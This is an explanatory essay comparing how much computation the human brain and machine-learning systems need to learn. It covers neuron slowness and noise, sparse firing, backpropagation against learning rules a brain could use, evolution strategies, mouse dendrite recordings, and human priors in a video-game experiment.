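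His narrower claim has problems too. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reproduces a calculation showing that an ordinary coaxial cable loses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, whereas Cannell's lower bound for a wire was 10. Byrnes, one of the winners, rejected the picture of a wire as a chain of tiny tiles that copy a bit from one to the next. On a wire as short as those inside a chip, the voltage rises along the whole length at once, so no energy is spent on copying. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, ended up "much more skeptical", though he still found many of the points about design trade-offs sensible.

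Carlsmith had already found a similar disagreement among the people he consulted. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel considers it very unlikely that the brain's computation is near Landauer's limit, and mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert presumes that evolution has highly optimised the brain's use of energy, because the brain uses so much of the body's supply. Both could be right, since the brain may be highly optimised for something made of ions and membranes and still use far more energy than physics requires.

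This argument is about joules per operation, so its outcome hardly affects the multiplier. Only one part of Cannell's case concerns the number of operations. He observes that people recognise objects in 100 milliseconds to a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps of about 10 milliseconds each, and infers that the brain's circuits are close to the best possible. But a circuit with few steps can still use many operations in each. Cannell calls his argument about the brain's software "softer and less quantitative" than the one about its hardware.

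### Slowness, noise and repeated feature detectors

Slow neurons make learning take years without adding to the number of operations. Neurons can fire at most about 1,000 times a second, a million times slower than a computer's clock, and on average they fire about once a second. (Carlsmith used 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives averages of 1.5 to 4, partly from rodents. Using 4 instead of 1 would raise the estimate of the brain's computation by 0.6 orders of magnitude.)

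The brain's slowness can waste operations indirectly, by ruling out algorithms that need fewer of them. A reader of *Brain Efficiency* imagined a way of processing images that needs far fewer operations but must run 1,000 steps in sequence. At 10 milliseconds a step, a brain would take 10 seconds to see a predator, so evolution could not have used the method, though a computer could. Byrnes gives the example of a 30-neuron circuit that keeps up a rhythm by passing a wave of activity around a loop. A program can produce the same rhythm by calculating a sine function. He also suspects that the whole cerebellum, the structure at the back of the brain that contains most of its neurons, exists mainly to make up for slow signals.

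Noise wastes operations more directly. A spike that arrives at a synapse often fails to release any neurotransmitter, and the usual remedy for unreliable signals is to average several of them. Averaging n independent signals reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so halving the noise takes four times as many operations. Byrnes thinks a single working connection plausibly needs a cluster of about 10 neighbouring synapses. Carlsmith's method would count that as ten operations where a machine might need one, an adjustment of −1 order of magnitude.

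Some of the noise is useful, though. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* (2021) describes a model network with unreliable synapses that was trained to recognise objects in images. The unreliability saved energy and helped the network learn new things without forgetting old ones. If noise helps in this way, engineers can add it to an artificial network with a few extra operations, and only where it is useful.

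Vision is the clearest case of duplicated work. A convolutional network, the standard design for image recognition before about 2020, learns one detector for a feature such as a vertical edge and applies it at every position in the image. The brain can't do this because it can't copy the strength of one synapse to a synapse elsewhere. By Byrnes's rough count, the first visual area has hundreds of thousands of small patches of cortex, each of which handles its own part of the scene and has to learn to detect edges separately.

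Sharing a detector across positions saves compute because the network needs fewer images to learn from. It doesn't reduce the work per image, since the network still has to apply the detector at every position. If an image has 10,000 positions, the shared detector gets up to 10,000 training examples from it, while each of 10,000 separate detectors gets one. Neighbouring positions look alike, so the true advantage is smaller, and it shrinks further once the detectors are good. Visual areas also make up only about 18% of the human cortex, which limits how much this matters overall. Language offers machines no such advantage, because words reach the brain one after another and can all pass through the same circuits. Nobody has a good estimate of how much extra learning the brain's duplication requires over a childhood, but the effect clearly favours machines.

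### What sparse firing saves

The brain's energy limits indirectly reduce the number of operations it performs. Spikes and synaptic signals use a lot of energy, so, as Chiel and colleagues explain, the brain's limited energy supply favours low firing rates. Most neurons are silent at any moment, and a synapse performs an operation only when a spike arrives. The brain can therefore use a very large network while performing few operations.

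GPUs are built for the opposite case. They are fastest when they multiply whole matrices, including all the zeros. In an exchange with Byrnes, Cannell worked out what it would cost to imitate a brain in this way. Both accepted about 1e14 synaptic events per second. But only about one in ten of the possible local connections in the cortex exists, so a matrix with room for all of them needs 1e15 entries for 1e14 synapses. The chip also has to go through the whole matrix about 100 times a second to catch spikes when they occur, although the average neuron fires only about once in that time:

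1e15 entries × 100 passes per second = 1e17 FLOP/s.

The dense imitation uses 1,000 times as many operations as the brain. A factor of 10 comes from connections the brain doesn't have, and a factor of 100 from neurons that aren't firing.

Byrnes replies that a chip need not copy the brain neuron by neuron. The brain may represent an idea by a scattered set of active neurons, but a program could give the idea a serial number and look it up. It could also replace a column of 100 neurons with one function that does the same job. He compares copying the brain literally to multiplying two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. In one real example, a nearly perfect imitation of the 3-megahertz Super Nintendo console strained a 3-gigahertz PC, while rougher imitations had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes would take off about a factor of 100 for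 implementing the brain's algorithm sensibly, though he says he offers no justification for the number.

Cannell and Byrnes also disagree about whether existing networks already match the brain's compute efficiency. Cannell estimates that the language areas of the cortex perform about 1e22 operations over a billion seconds, against 3e23 FLOP to train GPT-3, which would be an adjustment of +1.5. Byrnes instead compares the compute used for a single thought. If language areas are a tenth of the cortex and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, they perform 3e12 FLOP per thought. He estimates that one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes 3e11 FLOP, a tenth as much. The rule of 6 gives 1e12, which cuts GPT-3's advantage to a factor of three. Byrnes's comparison is looser because it treats processing one token as a thought. Cannell's compares learning in both systems, but GPT-3 doesn't have an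 adult's command of language, so +1.5 may be too low.

Sparse firing favours the brain, by at most three orders of magnitude on Cannell's figures and probably by much less. The full factor applies only to a machine that imitates neurons on dense hardware, and nobody trains AI that way. Sparse language models already make some of the same saving. If the brain is set at 1e17 FLOP/s based on Cannell's calculation, adding a further factor for sparsity would be double counting, because that figure already includes all the multiplications by zero.

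### Birth and slow growth

At birth, a human brain has at most 30% of its adult mass, compared with 40% to 65% in great apes, according to *There is an obstetrical dilemma* (2023). The traditional explanation is that a pelvis suited to walking upright leaves too little room for a larger head. *Take it to the limit* (2023) describes a rival explanation, that a mother's metabolism cannot support the fetus for longer, and treats the question as unsettled.

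Brain growth after birth also takes a lot of energy. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (2014) used brain scans to estimate how much glucose the brain consumes at each age. Consumption peaks in childhood at the equivalent of 66% of the body's resting energy use, and the body grows more slowly when the brain needs more glucose.

These limits cap the brain's size and how fast it can mature, but they barely change the count of operations. The usual calculation assumes a constant 1e15 FLOP/s from birth to 18. If a child's brain instead did twice as much computation as an adult's for ten of those years, the total would rise by only 0.2 orders of magnitude. Such a doubling is possible, given that *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations Do Not Support Elevated Non-oxidative Metabolism of Glucose Across Childhood* reports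 that synapse density peaks at age 2 or 3.

An unfinished brain may learn less from each experience, which would waste some of the early operations. It may also learn more. *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context* (2023) sets out the case that being born immature helps, because the child's surroundings can then shape circuits that are still forming. With plausible effects in both directions and no measurement of either, the best adjustment for slow growth is zero. (The small genome is a physical limit as well, but it restricts what a newborn starts with.)

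### One body and many copies

A person has one body and so one stream of experience, whereas thousands of copies of a digital model can learn from different experiences at once. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, describes the brain's hardware as "mortal" because what it learns is tied to one particular set of neurons and is lost when they die. A digital model's weights run equally well on any suitable computer, so the model can be copied and its knowledge can survive the loss of any one machine.

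In pooled learning, a thousand computers each load the same weights and read different text. Each computes the gradient for its own text, the computers average their gradients, and every copy of the network applies the same averaged update. The copies therefore stay identical, and each learns from all the text. People have to pass on what they learn through words and demonstrations, which is far slower.

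Training on many chips at once saves calendar time but not FLOP, because each token takes the same number of operations whichever chip processes it. The 1.8e26 FLOP model would take about 11,000 years to train on a single chip that delivers 5e14 useful FLOP/s, and 42 days on 100,000 such chips.

Pooling too many examples into each update raises the total computation. Averaging over more examples makes each update more accurate, but beyond some point the extra accuracy helps less than another update would. In 2021 Geiping and colleagues trained an image network in 3,000 updates instead of the usual 117,000, but each update used the whole training set, so the network processed about ten times as many images. Some learning also has to happen in order. Byrnes remarks that a student needs multiplication before advanced algebra.

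Copying a trained model saves the operations needed to train another. A country that needs a million engineers has to educate a million people, while a company can train one model and run a million copies. This greatly lowers the cost of an AI workforce, but the multiplier should not include the saving because it compares one training run with one upbringing.

In Hinton's account, digital hardware has the further advantage that it can run backpropagation, which requires knowing exactly what calculation produced an error. The brain is too noisy for this, so its synapses have to learn from whatever signals reach them.

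## Comparing backpropagation with learning rules a brain could use

If the brain can't run backpropagation, as Hinton argues, machines may learn more from each operation than brains do. How much more depends on what the brain does instead. Every network that learns has to work out how much each connection contributed to an error, which is called the credit assignment problem. Backpropagation solves it exactly. The alternatives range from trial and error, which would be far too slow in a network the size of a brain, to rules that use only signals available at a synapse and still come close to the exact answer.

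### Backpropagation on six weights

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units called A and B, and one output. Each hidden unit passes on the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and the output unit does the same with the activity of A and B. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2, and the correct output is 3. The forward pass gives:

A = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1

B = −0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5

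output = 2 × 1 + (−2) × 0.5 = 1

The loss here is half the squared difference between the output and the target, ½ × (1 − 3)² = 2. The error signal at the output is the slope of the loss with respect to the output, 1 − 3 = −2, so raising the output by a small amount lowers the loss by about twice that amount.

The backward pass computes the same kind of slope for the hidden units. A affects the output through a weight of 2, so its error is −2 × 2 = −4. B acts through a weight of −2, so its error is −2 × −2 = 4. A should therefore be more active and B less. The gradient for any weight is the activity entering it multiplied by the error at the unit it feeds.

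| Weight | Value | Activity entering | Error at receiving unit | Gradient | Value after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to A | 0.5 | 1 | −4 | −4 | 0.54 |
| Input 2 to A | 0.25 | 2 | −4 | −8 | 0.33 |
| Input 1 to B | −0.5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | −0.54 |
| Input 2 to B | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.42 |
| A to output | 2 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 2.02 |
| B to output | −2 | 0.5 | −2 | −1 | −1.99 |

The last column shows each weight after subtracting 0.01 times its gradient. The new weights raise the output from 1 to 1.83 and reduce the loss from 2 to 0.69.

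A more obvious way to get the same gradients is to change each weight slightly, one at a time, and rerun the network to see how the loss changes. Raising the weight from input 2 to A by 0.001 lowers the loss by 0.008, which gives the −8 in the table. But this takes an extra forward pass for every weight, which means six extra passes here and a trillion in a network with a trillion weights.

Backpropagation avoids this because it uses the error at A for every weight that feeds A, and computes each layer's errors directly from those of the layer above. The backward pass handles each connection twice, once to carry the error back and once to combine the error with the incoming activity, so it takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, as in the rule of 6, however large the network is. This produces the exact gradient for every parameter on the examples just processed.

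### What a brain would need to do the same

In the example, the error at B came from multiplying the output's error by −2, the same weight that carried B's activity forward. A synapse transmits in only one direction, so a brain would have to send errors back along other fibres, through synapses with matching strengths. Researchers call this the weight transport problem. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* explains that a neuron receives other neurons' outputs but has no access to those neurons' synaptic weights. It is hard to see what would keep the two sets of synapses matched while learning changes one of them.

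Timing is another difficulty. A computer finishes the forward pass before it starts the backward pass, but the cortex receives new input continuously and has no obvious switch between responding to input and learning from it. The gradient also depends on activity from the forward pass, and the neurons may be responding to something else by the time an error signal has come back through several brain areas. Each synapse would therefore need some record of its earlier activity.

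Errors can also be positive or negative. A's error was −4 and B's was 4, but a neuron can't fire fewer than zero times a second, so its firing rate can't directly represent both. Objections like these led Francis Crick to write in 1989 that the brain was unlikely to use backpropagation.

None of these problems clearly rules out backpropagation in the brain. *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated cortex in which one group of neurons carries ordinary activity while another carries errors. Both run continuously, with no separate phases. Each neuron's output depends on how fast its voltage is changing as well as on the voltage itself, which compensates for delays. The feedback synapses could learn to match the forward ones by exploiting random noise in the network, although the simulation gave them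 noisy copies of the forward weights to save computing time. The model doesn't explain how neurons could represent both positive and negative errors, but the paper suggests that separate populations might handle each.

The simulated cortex performed about as well as an ordinary network trained by backpropagation on tasks that involved up to five areas in sequence. Two rival models, which compute errors inside the dendrites (the branches that receive a neuron's inputs), did not scale beyond two areas. The five-area result is less impressive because an ordinary network did just as well on that task when only its last three areas learned. Still, the work makes it difficult to argue that cortex could not run something like backpropagation.

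### The cost of guessing

The crudest alternative is to change every weight slightly at random, check whether the network does better, and keep the change in proportion to the improvement. This requires only a single number broadcast to every synapse, with no error pathway. The brain has broadcast signals of roughly this kind, such as dopamine.

With many weights, a random change is rarely well aligned with the gradient. If there are N weights, the change is a random direction in N-dimensional space, and its squared cosines with any N perpendicular axes add up to 1. No axis is special, so each squared cosine averages 1/N. We can choose the axes so that the true gradient lies along one of them. The squared cosine between a single trial's estimate and the gradient is therefore about 1/N, and nearly all of the estimate is noise.

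Averaging many trials helps, because the useful part is the same each time and the noise partly cancels. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, prove a result for random changes of this kind when the loss is close to a straight line nearby. With K trials,

squared error of the estimate ÷ squared length of the gradient = (N + 1) ÷ K.

Signal and noise are equal when K, the number of trials averaged, is about N, the number of weights. Language models with 8 billion parameters can have square weight matrices 4,096 units wide, each with 17 million weights. Estimating the gradient for one such matrix even this roughly would take 17 million trials, while backpropagation computes it exactly with one forward and one backward pass. Taking a small step after every trial instead of averaging doesn't help, because each step would have to be about N times smaller to keep the noise from undoing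 the progress, and the network would need about N times as many steps.

A brain could do much better by varying the activity of its neurons instead of the strengths of its synapses. The gradient of a weight is the incoming activity times the receiving unit's error. The incoming activity is available at the synapse, so the brain only has to estimate one error per neuron instead of one gradient per weight. This reduces the number of unknowns from 17 million to 4,096 for the matrix above, and from at least 1e14 to 1e11 for a human brain.

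Even 1e11 trials is far too many. A person is awake for about 4e8 seconds before turning 18, so at one trial a second, 1e11 trials would take more than 250 childhoods and yield a single gradient estimate that was half noise. If behaviour unfolds over many moments, each neuron has a separate error at each moment, and the number of trials needed rises further. So either the brain has better feedback than a broadcast signal, or the problem it faces has far fewer dimensions than the brain has neurons.

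### When few directions matter

The number of dimensions that matter may be smaller than the number of weights. Random changes to the weights do harm only in directions where the loss curves, because moving the weights in flat directions doesn't affect what the network does. The number of trials needed then depends on the *effective dimension*, which is roughly the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest curvature. If a network has a billion weights but its loss curves appreciably in only 100 directions, a few hundred trials may be enough.

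Recent work that trains language models with evolution strategies suggests that this happens in practice. These methods make randomly altered copies of a model, score each copy, and move the weights towards the copies that did well. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) adjusted every parameter of models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 altered copies per update. By the argument above, 30 copies of a model with 7 billion parameters should give a squared alignment of about 4e-9. Yet on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, the method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 31% to 67%. Standard reinforcement learning reached 53% to 55%.

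Evolution strategies beat an estimated gradient here, not an exact one. Reinforcement learning uses backpropagation, but its reward is a single score for a whole answer and can't be differentiated. The training program has to estimate how the weights affect the reward from a sample of answers, so both methods relied on estimates.

Researchers disagree about how few copies are enough, but the numbers they report are far below a billion. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a model with half a billion parameters needed at least 32 copies for stable progress on school mathematics, while models with 1.5 and 3 billion depended much less on the number. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) improved models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters using just 2 copies, after removing a step that rescales the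 scores. They attribute many earlier failures with small populations to that step.

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) describes training runs in which every altered copy scores worse than the original model, yet the weighted average of the alterations improves it. A possible explanation is that any random change does some general damage, which all the copies share. This damage cancels out when the method compares the copies with one another, and the small differences that remain carry information about the gradient. For a loss that slopes evenly, *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) shows that the average update points exactly along the gradient and that the noise around it is mostly a random walk in every direction. Most of the movement is therefore wasted, but it does no harm where the landscape is flat.

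These experiments all begin with a capable model that backpropagation has already trained. Learning from scratch is much harder. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from random weights without gradients, using populations from 2 to 1,048,576. A population of 2 did far worse than larger ones on the same data. The largest population reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a network trained with backpropagation, but took about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

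The better score doesn't show that guessing beats gradients given enough compute, because the two networks had different designs and the baseline used a plain form of gradient descent that works poorly for language models. The factor of 180 is more informative, because it is that large even for a tiny model and a method carefully designed to keep the compute per guess low. An adult learning a new card game may be in a position like fine-tuning, where few directions matter, but this is less likely for an infant learning to see.

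### Rules that send each neuron its own feedback

Some learning rules fall between exact gradients and blind guessing because they give each neuron its own, imperfect error signal. The simplest is feedback alignment, which Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues introduced in 2016. It runs backpropagation but sends the errors back through random weights that stay fixed during training. In the six-weight example, the backward pass would use, say, 0.7 and 0.3 in place of 2 and −2.

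Sending errors back through random weights works surprisingly well because the forward weights gradually align with the random ones. An error changes a hidden unit's activity in proportion to the unit's feedback weight. The weight from that unit to the output then changes in proportion to the activity times the error. Because the error enters twice, its sign cancels, and the forward weight moves towards the feedback weight. Until the weights align, each update is less accurate than a true gradient step, and Quanta Magazine reports that large, deep networks need much more data to train this way.

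Target propagation sends back a desired activity instead of an error. Each layer learns an approximate inverse of the layer above it, which converts "the output should have been 3" into "the hidden units should have been at these values". Each layer can then adjust its own weights to get closer to its target. The method's weakness is that errors in the inverses build up from layer to layer.

In equilibrium propagation, which Yoshua Bengio's team proposed in 2017, connections run both ways and the network settles into a stable state for each input. The output is then nudged slightly towards the right answer, and the network settles again. Each synapse changes according to how the activity of the two neurons it connects differs between the two stable states. With symmetric connections and a very small nudge, that difference gives the gradient. The drawback is that the network has to settle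 twice for each example.

Predictive coding starts from a theory of perception. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, separate units signal the prediction errors, and activity across the network shifts until the errors are as small as possible. The weights then change to reduce the remaining errors. Beren Millidge, one of its main developers, told Quanta Magazine that such networks can come very close to the gradients of backpropagation, but need several rounds of adjusting their activity for each backward pass. These rounds also have to finish before the input changes.

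In *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues argued that several of these ideas share a principle. The cortex has many feedback connections. It is hard to see how they could deliver errors in the strict form that backpropagation requires, but they could push lower-level neurons towards activity that would have produced a better result. The difference between a neuron's activity with and without this feedback then approximates the error, and is available locally to the neuron's synapses. A rise or fall in activity can also represent the sign of the error.

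### How well the rules scale

For a long time the evidence was discouraging. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018) tested versions of feedback alignment and target propagation on three image collections. Many did well on MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, but they did significantly worse than backpropagation on the photographs in CIFAR and ImageNet. The gap was widest in networks that have separate weights for each patch of the image, as the visual cortex does.

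Those results count against particular rules but don't show that every local rule must fail. *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) tested feedback weights that match the forward ones only in sign, and they performed nearly as well as backpropagation on ImageNet. The weight transport problem is much easier if a brain needs to get only the signs right. Pieter Roelfsema's group combined a global reward signal with attention, which marks the neurons responsible for an action. The group told Quanta Magazine that their deep networks learned only two to three times more slowly than with backpropagation.

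Newer networks are deeper but not much bigger. In 2025 Innocenti and colleagues trained predictive coding networks with up to 128 layers, though only on simple image classification. The five-area cortical model of Max and colleagues is more realistic but far smaller. *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* (2026) proposes that feedback controls bursts of spikes in the dendrites, and that different types of inhibitory neuron direct this feedback. It reports learning on complex image recognition and on tasks with rewards.

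All of these networks are tiny compared with a modern language model, partly because people have invested so little in them. AI chips and software are built around backpropagation, and a company has no reason to spend a large training budget on a rule whose main appeal is that neurons could follow it. The poor scaling is therefore moderate evidence that the known local rules are worse than backpropagation, and weaker evidence about whatever rule the brain uses, which has to work at the size of a brain.

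### Settling on an answer before changing the weights

Some researchers think the brain's learning rule is better than backpropagation. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) make the most developed case in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*. They study predictive coding networks whose activity settles completely before any weights change, a process they call *prospective configuration*. The network first finds the activity it should have had, then adjusts its weights to make that activity more likely.

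Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, because of an ear injury. The simplest network for this has one input (the river), one hidden unit and two outputs (sound and smell). All the weights start at 1, so both expectations are 1. The right answers are now 0 for sound and 1 for smell.

Backpropagation lowers the weight to the sound output and the weight from the river to the hidden unit, since both contributed to the mistake. With Song and colleagues' learning rate of 0.2 and simple linear units, one update lowers the expected sound from 1 to 0.64. But it also lowers the expected smell from 1 to 0.80, although the original expectation of smell was correct.

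In prospective configuration, the hidden unit first settles at 2/3, the value that best fits the input and both correct outputs. At that value, the prediction for sound is too high and the prediction for smell is too low, so the update weakens the connection to sound and strengthens the one to smell. Expected sound falls to 0.85, and expected smell falls only to 0.97. The predictions change less in one step than with backpropagation, but for the same improvement in sound, the prediction for smell worsens by less than a third as much.

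Song and colleagues then compared the two rules on larger problems, choosing the best learning rate for each. Most tests trained a four-layer network with 32 units in each hidden layer on FashionMNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothes in ten categories. Prospective configuration learned faster than backpropagation when the weights changed after every picture instead of after a batch, and when there were few training pictures. It also forgot less when training alternated between two tasks. Its lead was especially large when the experimenters kept reshuffling the labels of half the categories. In a 15-layer network trained on 60 pictures per category, its error fell faster, and the gap between the rules grew with depth. It also did better with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

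These comparisons count examples or passes through the data, so they leave out the large amount of computation that settling takes. The standard setup allowed up to 128 steps and usually stopped at around 60. Each step uses every weight twice, once to make predictions and once to pass back errors, for about 4 FLOP per weight. Sixty steps and the final update come to about 240 FLOP per weight, against 6 for backpropagation, so on a digital computer the method would need to learn from a fortieth as many examples to match backpropagation's total compute. Song and colleagues acknowledge how much computation settling takes and point to a faster variant that changes the weights after each settling step.

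If a brain's neurons settle by exchanging spikes, its 1e15 FLOP/s already includes those spikes. But settling takes time, 0.6 seconds for 60 steps of 10 milliseconds each.

The small size of the networks is a bigger worry. Song and colleagues kept them small because large networks exceed 95% accuracy on FashionMNIST with either rule, which leaves no difference to measure. The advantage over backpropagation therefore appears when units, data or batch size are limited, but machines are usually trained with plenty of all three.

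Song and colleagues also point to experiments on people. In one, participants moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. Later, some trials paired the red background with the force previously used with blue. These trials changed how participants moved when the blue background returned, even though it had not appeared in the meantime. A six-unit network with prospective configuration reproduces this effect because the familiar force partly activates the hidden unit for the blue situation, which lets that unit's connections change. The same network trained by backpropagation does not reproduce it because the blue unit stays inactive.

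This result is decent evidence that people work out which situation they are in before they learn from a mistake, but weaker evidence about the rule that changes their synapses. A larger network trained by backpropagation can also learn to infer its situation, as language models do from a prompt, so the result rules out backpropagation only in networks too simple to make that inference.

### Neuron-specific signals in the cortex of mice

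Until recently, nobody had seen anything in a living brain that looked like an error signal for an individual neuron. Such signals were hard to identify because experimenters do not know how a given neuron contributes to a task, and so can't say what its error should be. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by setting each neuron's contribution themselves. *Nature* published the final version in February 2026.

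Eight to ten neurons in a mouse's cortex controlled the angle of a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in half of them turned the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the other half turned it away. The mouse earned a reward when the pattern reached the target, and all six mice learned the task. A microscope recorded each neuron's activity close to the cell body and far out on its dendrites, where feedback from other brain areas is thought to arrive. The experiment measured how much stronger or weaker the dendrite's response was than the cell body's activity would predict.

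While the error was shrinking, the dendrites of the helpful neurons responded more strongly than expected and those of the unhelpful neurons more weakly. The pattern reversed when the error was growing. This happened in all six mice. A single broadcast signal would have affected both groups in the same way. When the researchers activated inhibitory neurons that act on these dendrites, the signals disappeared and the mice failed to learn. Mark Harnett, who led the team, told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that learning from broadcast chemicals such as dopamine works but is inefficient, because every synapse receives the same signal.

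This makes it less likely that the cortex learns by pure guessing, but it doesn't establish that the cortex computes gradients. The signals were faint, and a program using them to predict whether a trial would succeed was right 57% of the time, against 50% for chance. They tracked how fast the error was changing, whereas ordinary backpropagation uses the error itself. Francioni and colleagues leave open whether the signals change synapses or only affect activity in the moment, and inhibiting dendrites could disturb learning in other ways. The task also doesn't show how an error would travel back through many brain areas.

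*Modeling unsigned temporal difference errors in apical dendrites of L5 neurons* (2025) offers a competing interpretation, describing dendritic responses that seem to carry only the size of a surprise. In this interpretation, feedback strengthens whichever neurons matter at the moment, and the brain assigns credit in two steps without sending each neuron its own error.

### How large the machine's advantage could be

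If the brain's learning rule needs ten times as many examples as backpropagation, the brain must do ten times as much computation for the same result, which is an adjustment of −1 order of magnitude. If the brain's rule is about as good as Roelfsema's, which is two to three times slower than backpropagation, the adjustment is −0.3 to −0.5.

The brain may have a small offsetting advantage. The backward pass takes two thirds of a machine's training computation. If the brain's error signals travel along with its ordinary activity and need almost no extra computation, the brain could save up to a factor of three, or +0.5 orders of magnitude. A brain that approximates gradients fairly well would therefore have a learning rule about as compute-efficient as the machine's, and the net adjustment would be close to zero.

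With crude rules, the adjustment can be very large. If the brain learned mostly from broadcast rewards, and a typical skill had an effective dimension of 1,000, the machine's advantage could approach three orders of magnitude. That is unlikely to describe most human learning, because the mouse recordings suggest that better signals exist, and people learn a great deal from few trials, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that wastes nearly all of them. A reasonable central value for the adjustment is about −0.5, with a range from −2 to +0.5. The range extends further below zero than above it because no local rule has yet matched backpropagation on a large problem, and Song and colleagues' evidence for a better one comes from small networks.

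It also matters whether backpropagation leaves much room for improvement. A gradient gives the best direction for a very small step, but not how far to go or how to allow for curvature. The optimiser determines both. AdamW, the usual choice, scales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients. Muon, introduced in 2024, adjusts the update to each weight matrix as a whole, so that directions with weak gradients move as far as those with strong ones.

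Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported in 2025 that Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about half the training FLOP. Later that year, Wen and colleagues at Stanford tuned a range of optimisers more carefully and found a smaller gain. The best were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Together, the two studies put the gain between 0.04 and 0.3 orders of magnitude. With a large batch of examples, the averaged gradient is already accurate, so a better optimiser can only take better steps with the same information. A brain that had exact gradients and used them as well as Muon does would therefore gain at most a factor of two over a machine running AdamW. To gain a factor of ten or more from its learning rule, it would have to learn something from each experience that the gradient doesn't contain.

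## Deciding how much credit evolution's head start deserves

A learner can get more out of an experience than the gradient contains if it already has good expectations about the world, known as a prior or inductive bias. Newborns inherit some of their priors from evolution, and a count of computation that starts at birth leaves out evolution's work. How much to adjust the count depends on how much of people's learning speed comes from innate priors, and on how much computation it would take to give a machine the same ones.

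### How a prior saves data

Suppose an animal has to find out whether red berries make it ill. Either they always do, or they are harmless and the animal happens to fall ill after half of its meals anyway. Illness after a meal of red berries is certain in the first case and has a 50% chance in the second, so by Bayes' rule every bad meal doubles the odds that the berries are to blame:

new odds = old odds × (1 ÷ 0.5).

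An animal that starts with even odds reaches 128 to 1 after seven bad meals, which makes it more than 99% sure. Now take an animal with no inborn reason to suspect the colour of its food. Red berries are one of 1,000 explanations it could consider, and it gives each the same probability. Its odds start at 1 to 999, and it needs 17 bad meals to become as sure. (This assumes that under each of the other explanations, a meal of red berries still has a 50% chance of preceding illness.)

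The better prior saved ten meals. Each bad meal supplies one bit of evidence, and a prior that is 1,000 times better is worth ten bits, because 2^10 is about 1,000. The saving is a fixed number of observations, so it matters less as the animal learns more about the same berries. But it recurs with every new food, so over 50 foods the animal saves 500 meals, unless its rival notices after the first few that colour is usually a good clue and starts to suspect colour too. A learner that starts without the better prior needs the extra observations for every new thing it learns, unless it can improve its own prior in this way, in which case it needs them only about once.

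### What people bring to a new game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on familiar visual cues. They built a game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster, and they gave players no instructions. They then redrew the game in several ways, usually without changing how it worked, and had 120 new people play each version.

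| What the experimenters hid or changed | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 |
| Direction of gravity, or of the arrow keys | about 3 |
| How to climb a ladder | 3.6 |
| What objects are (all became plain blocks) | 4.3 |
| Which surfaces support or lead upwards | 4.7 |
| What objects are (dangers looked like treats, and ladders like fire) | 6.1 |
| Which platforms and ladders are alike | 7.6 |
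| Where the objects are | 7.7 |
| All the visual cues about objects at once | 20 |

In the last version, players moved almost at random and died 40 times on average, compared with about 3 in the original. Many gave up before the end, so the 20-minute average may understate the difficulty.

The redrawn games might simply have been harder to see. To check this, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning program on a smaller version of the game. The program started with no knowledge of keys or monsters, and hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces were usable did not significantly affect it. Hiding similarity roughly halved its speed, probably because convolutional networks are built to treat similar patches of an image as meaning similar things.

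The program took about 4 million actions to finish the small game, while people took about 3,000 in just under a minute. At that rate, 20 minutes of play comes to about 60,000 actions. So people who had lost most of their visual cues finished a larger game with less than a sixtieth of the experience the program needed on the small one. They still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals, so the experiment can't show how much of their advantage came from this knowledge and how much from a better learning procedure.

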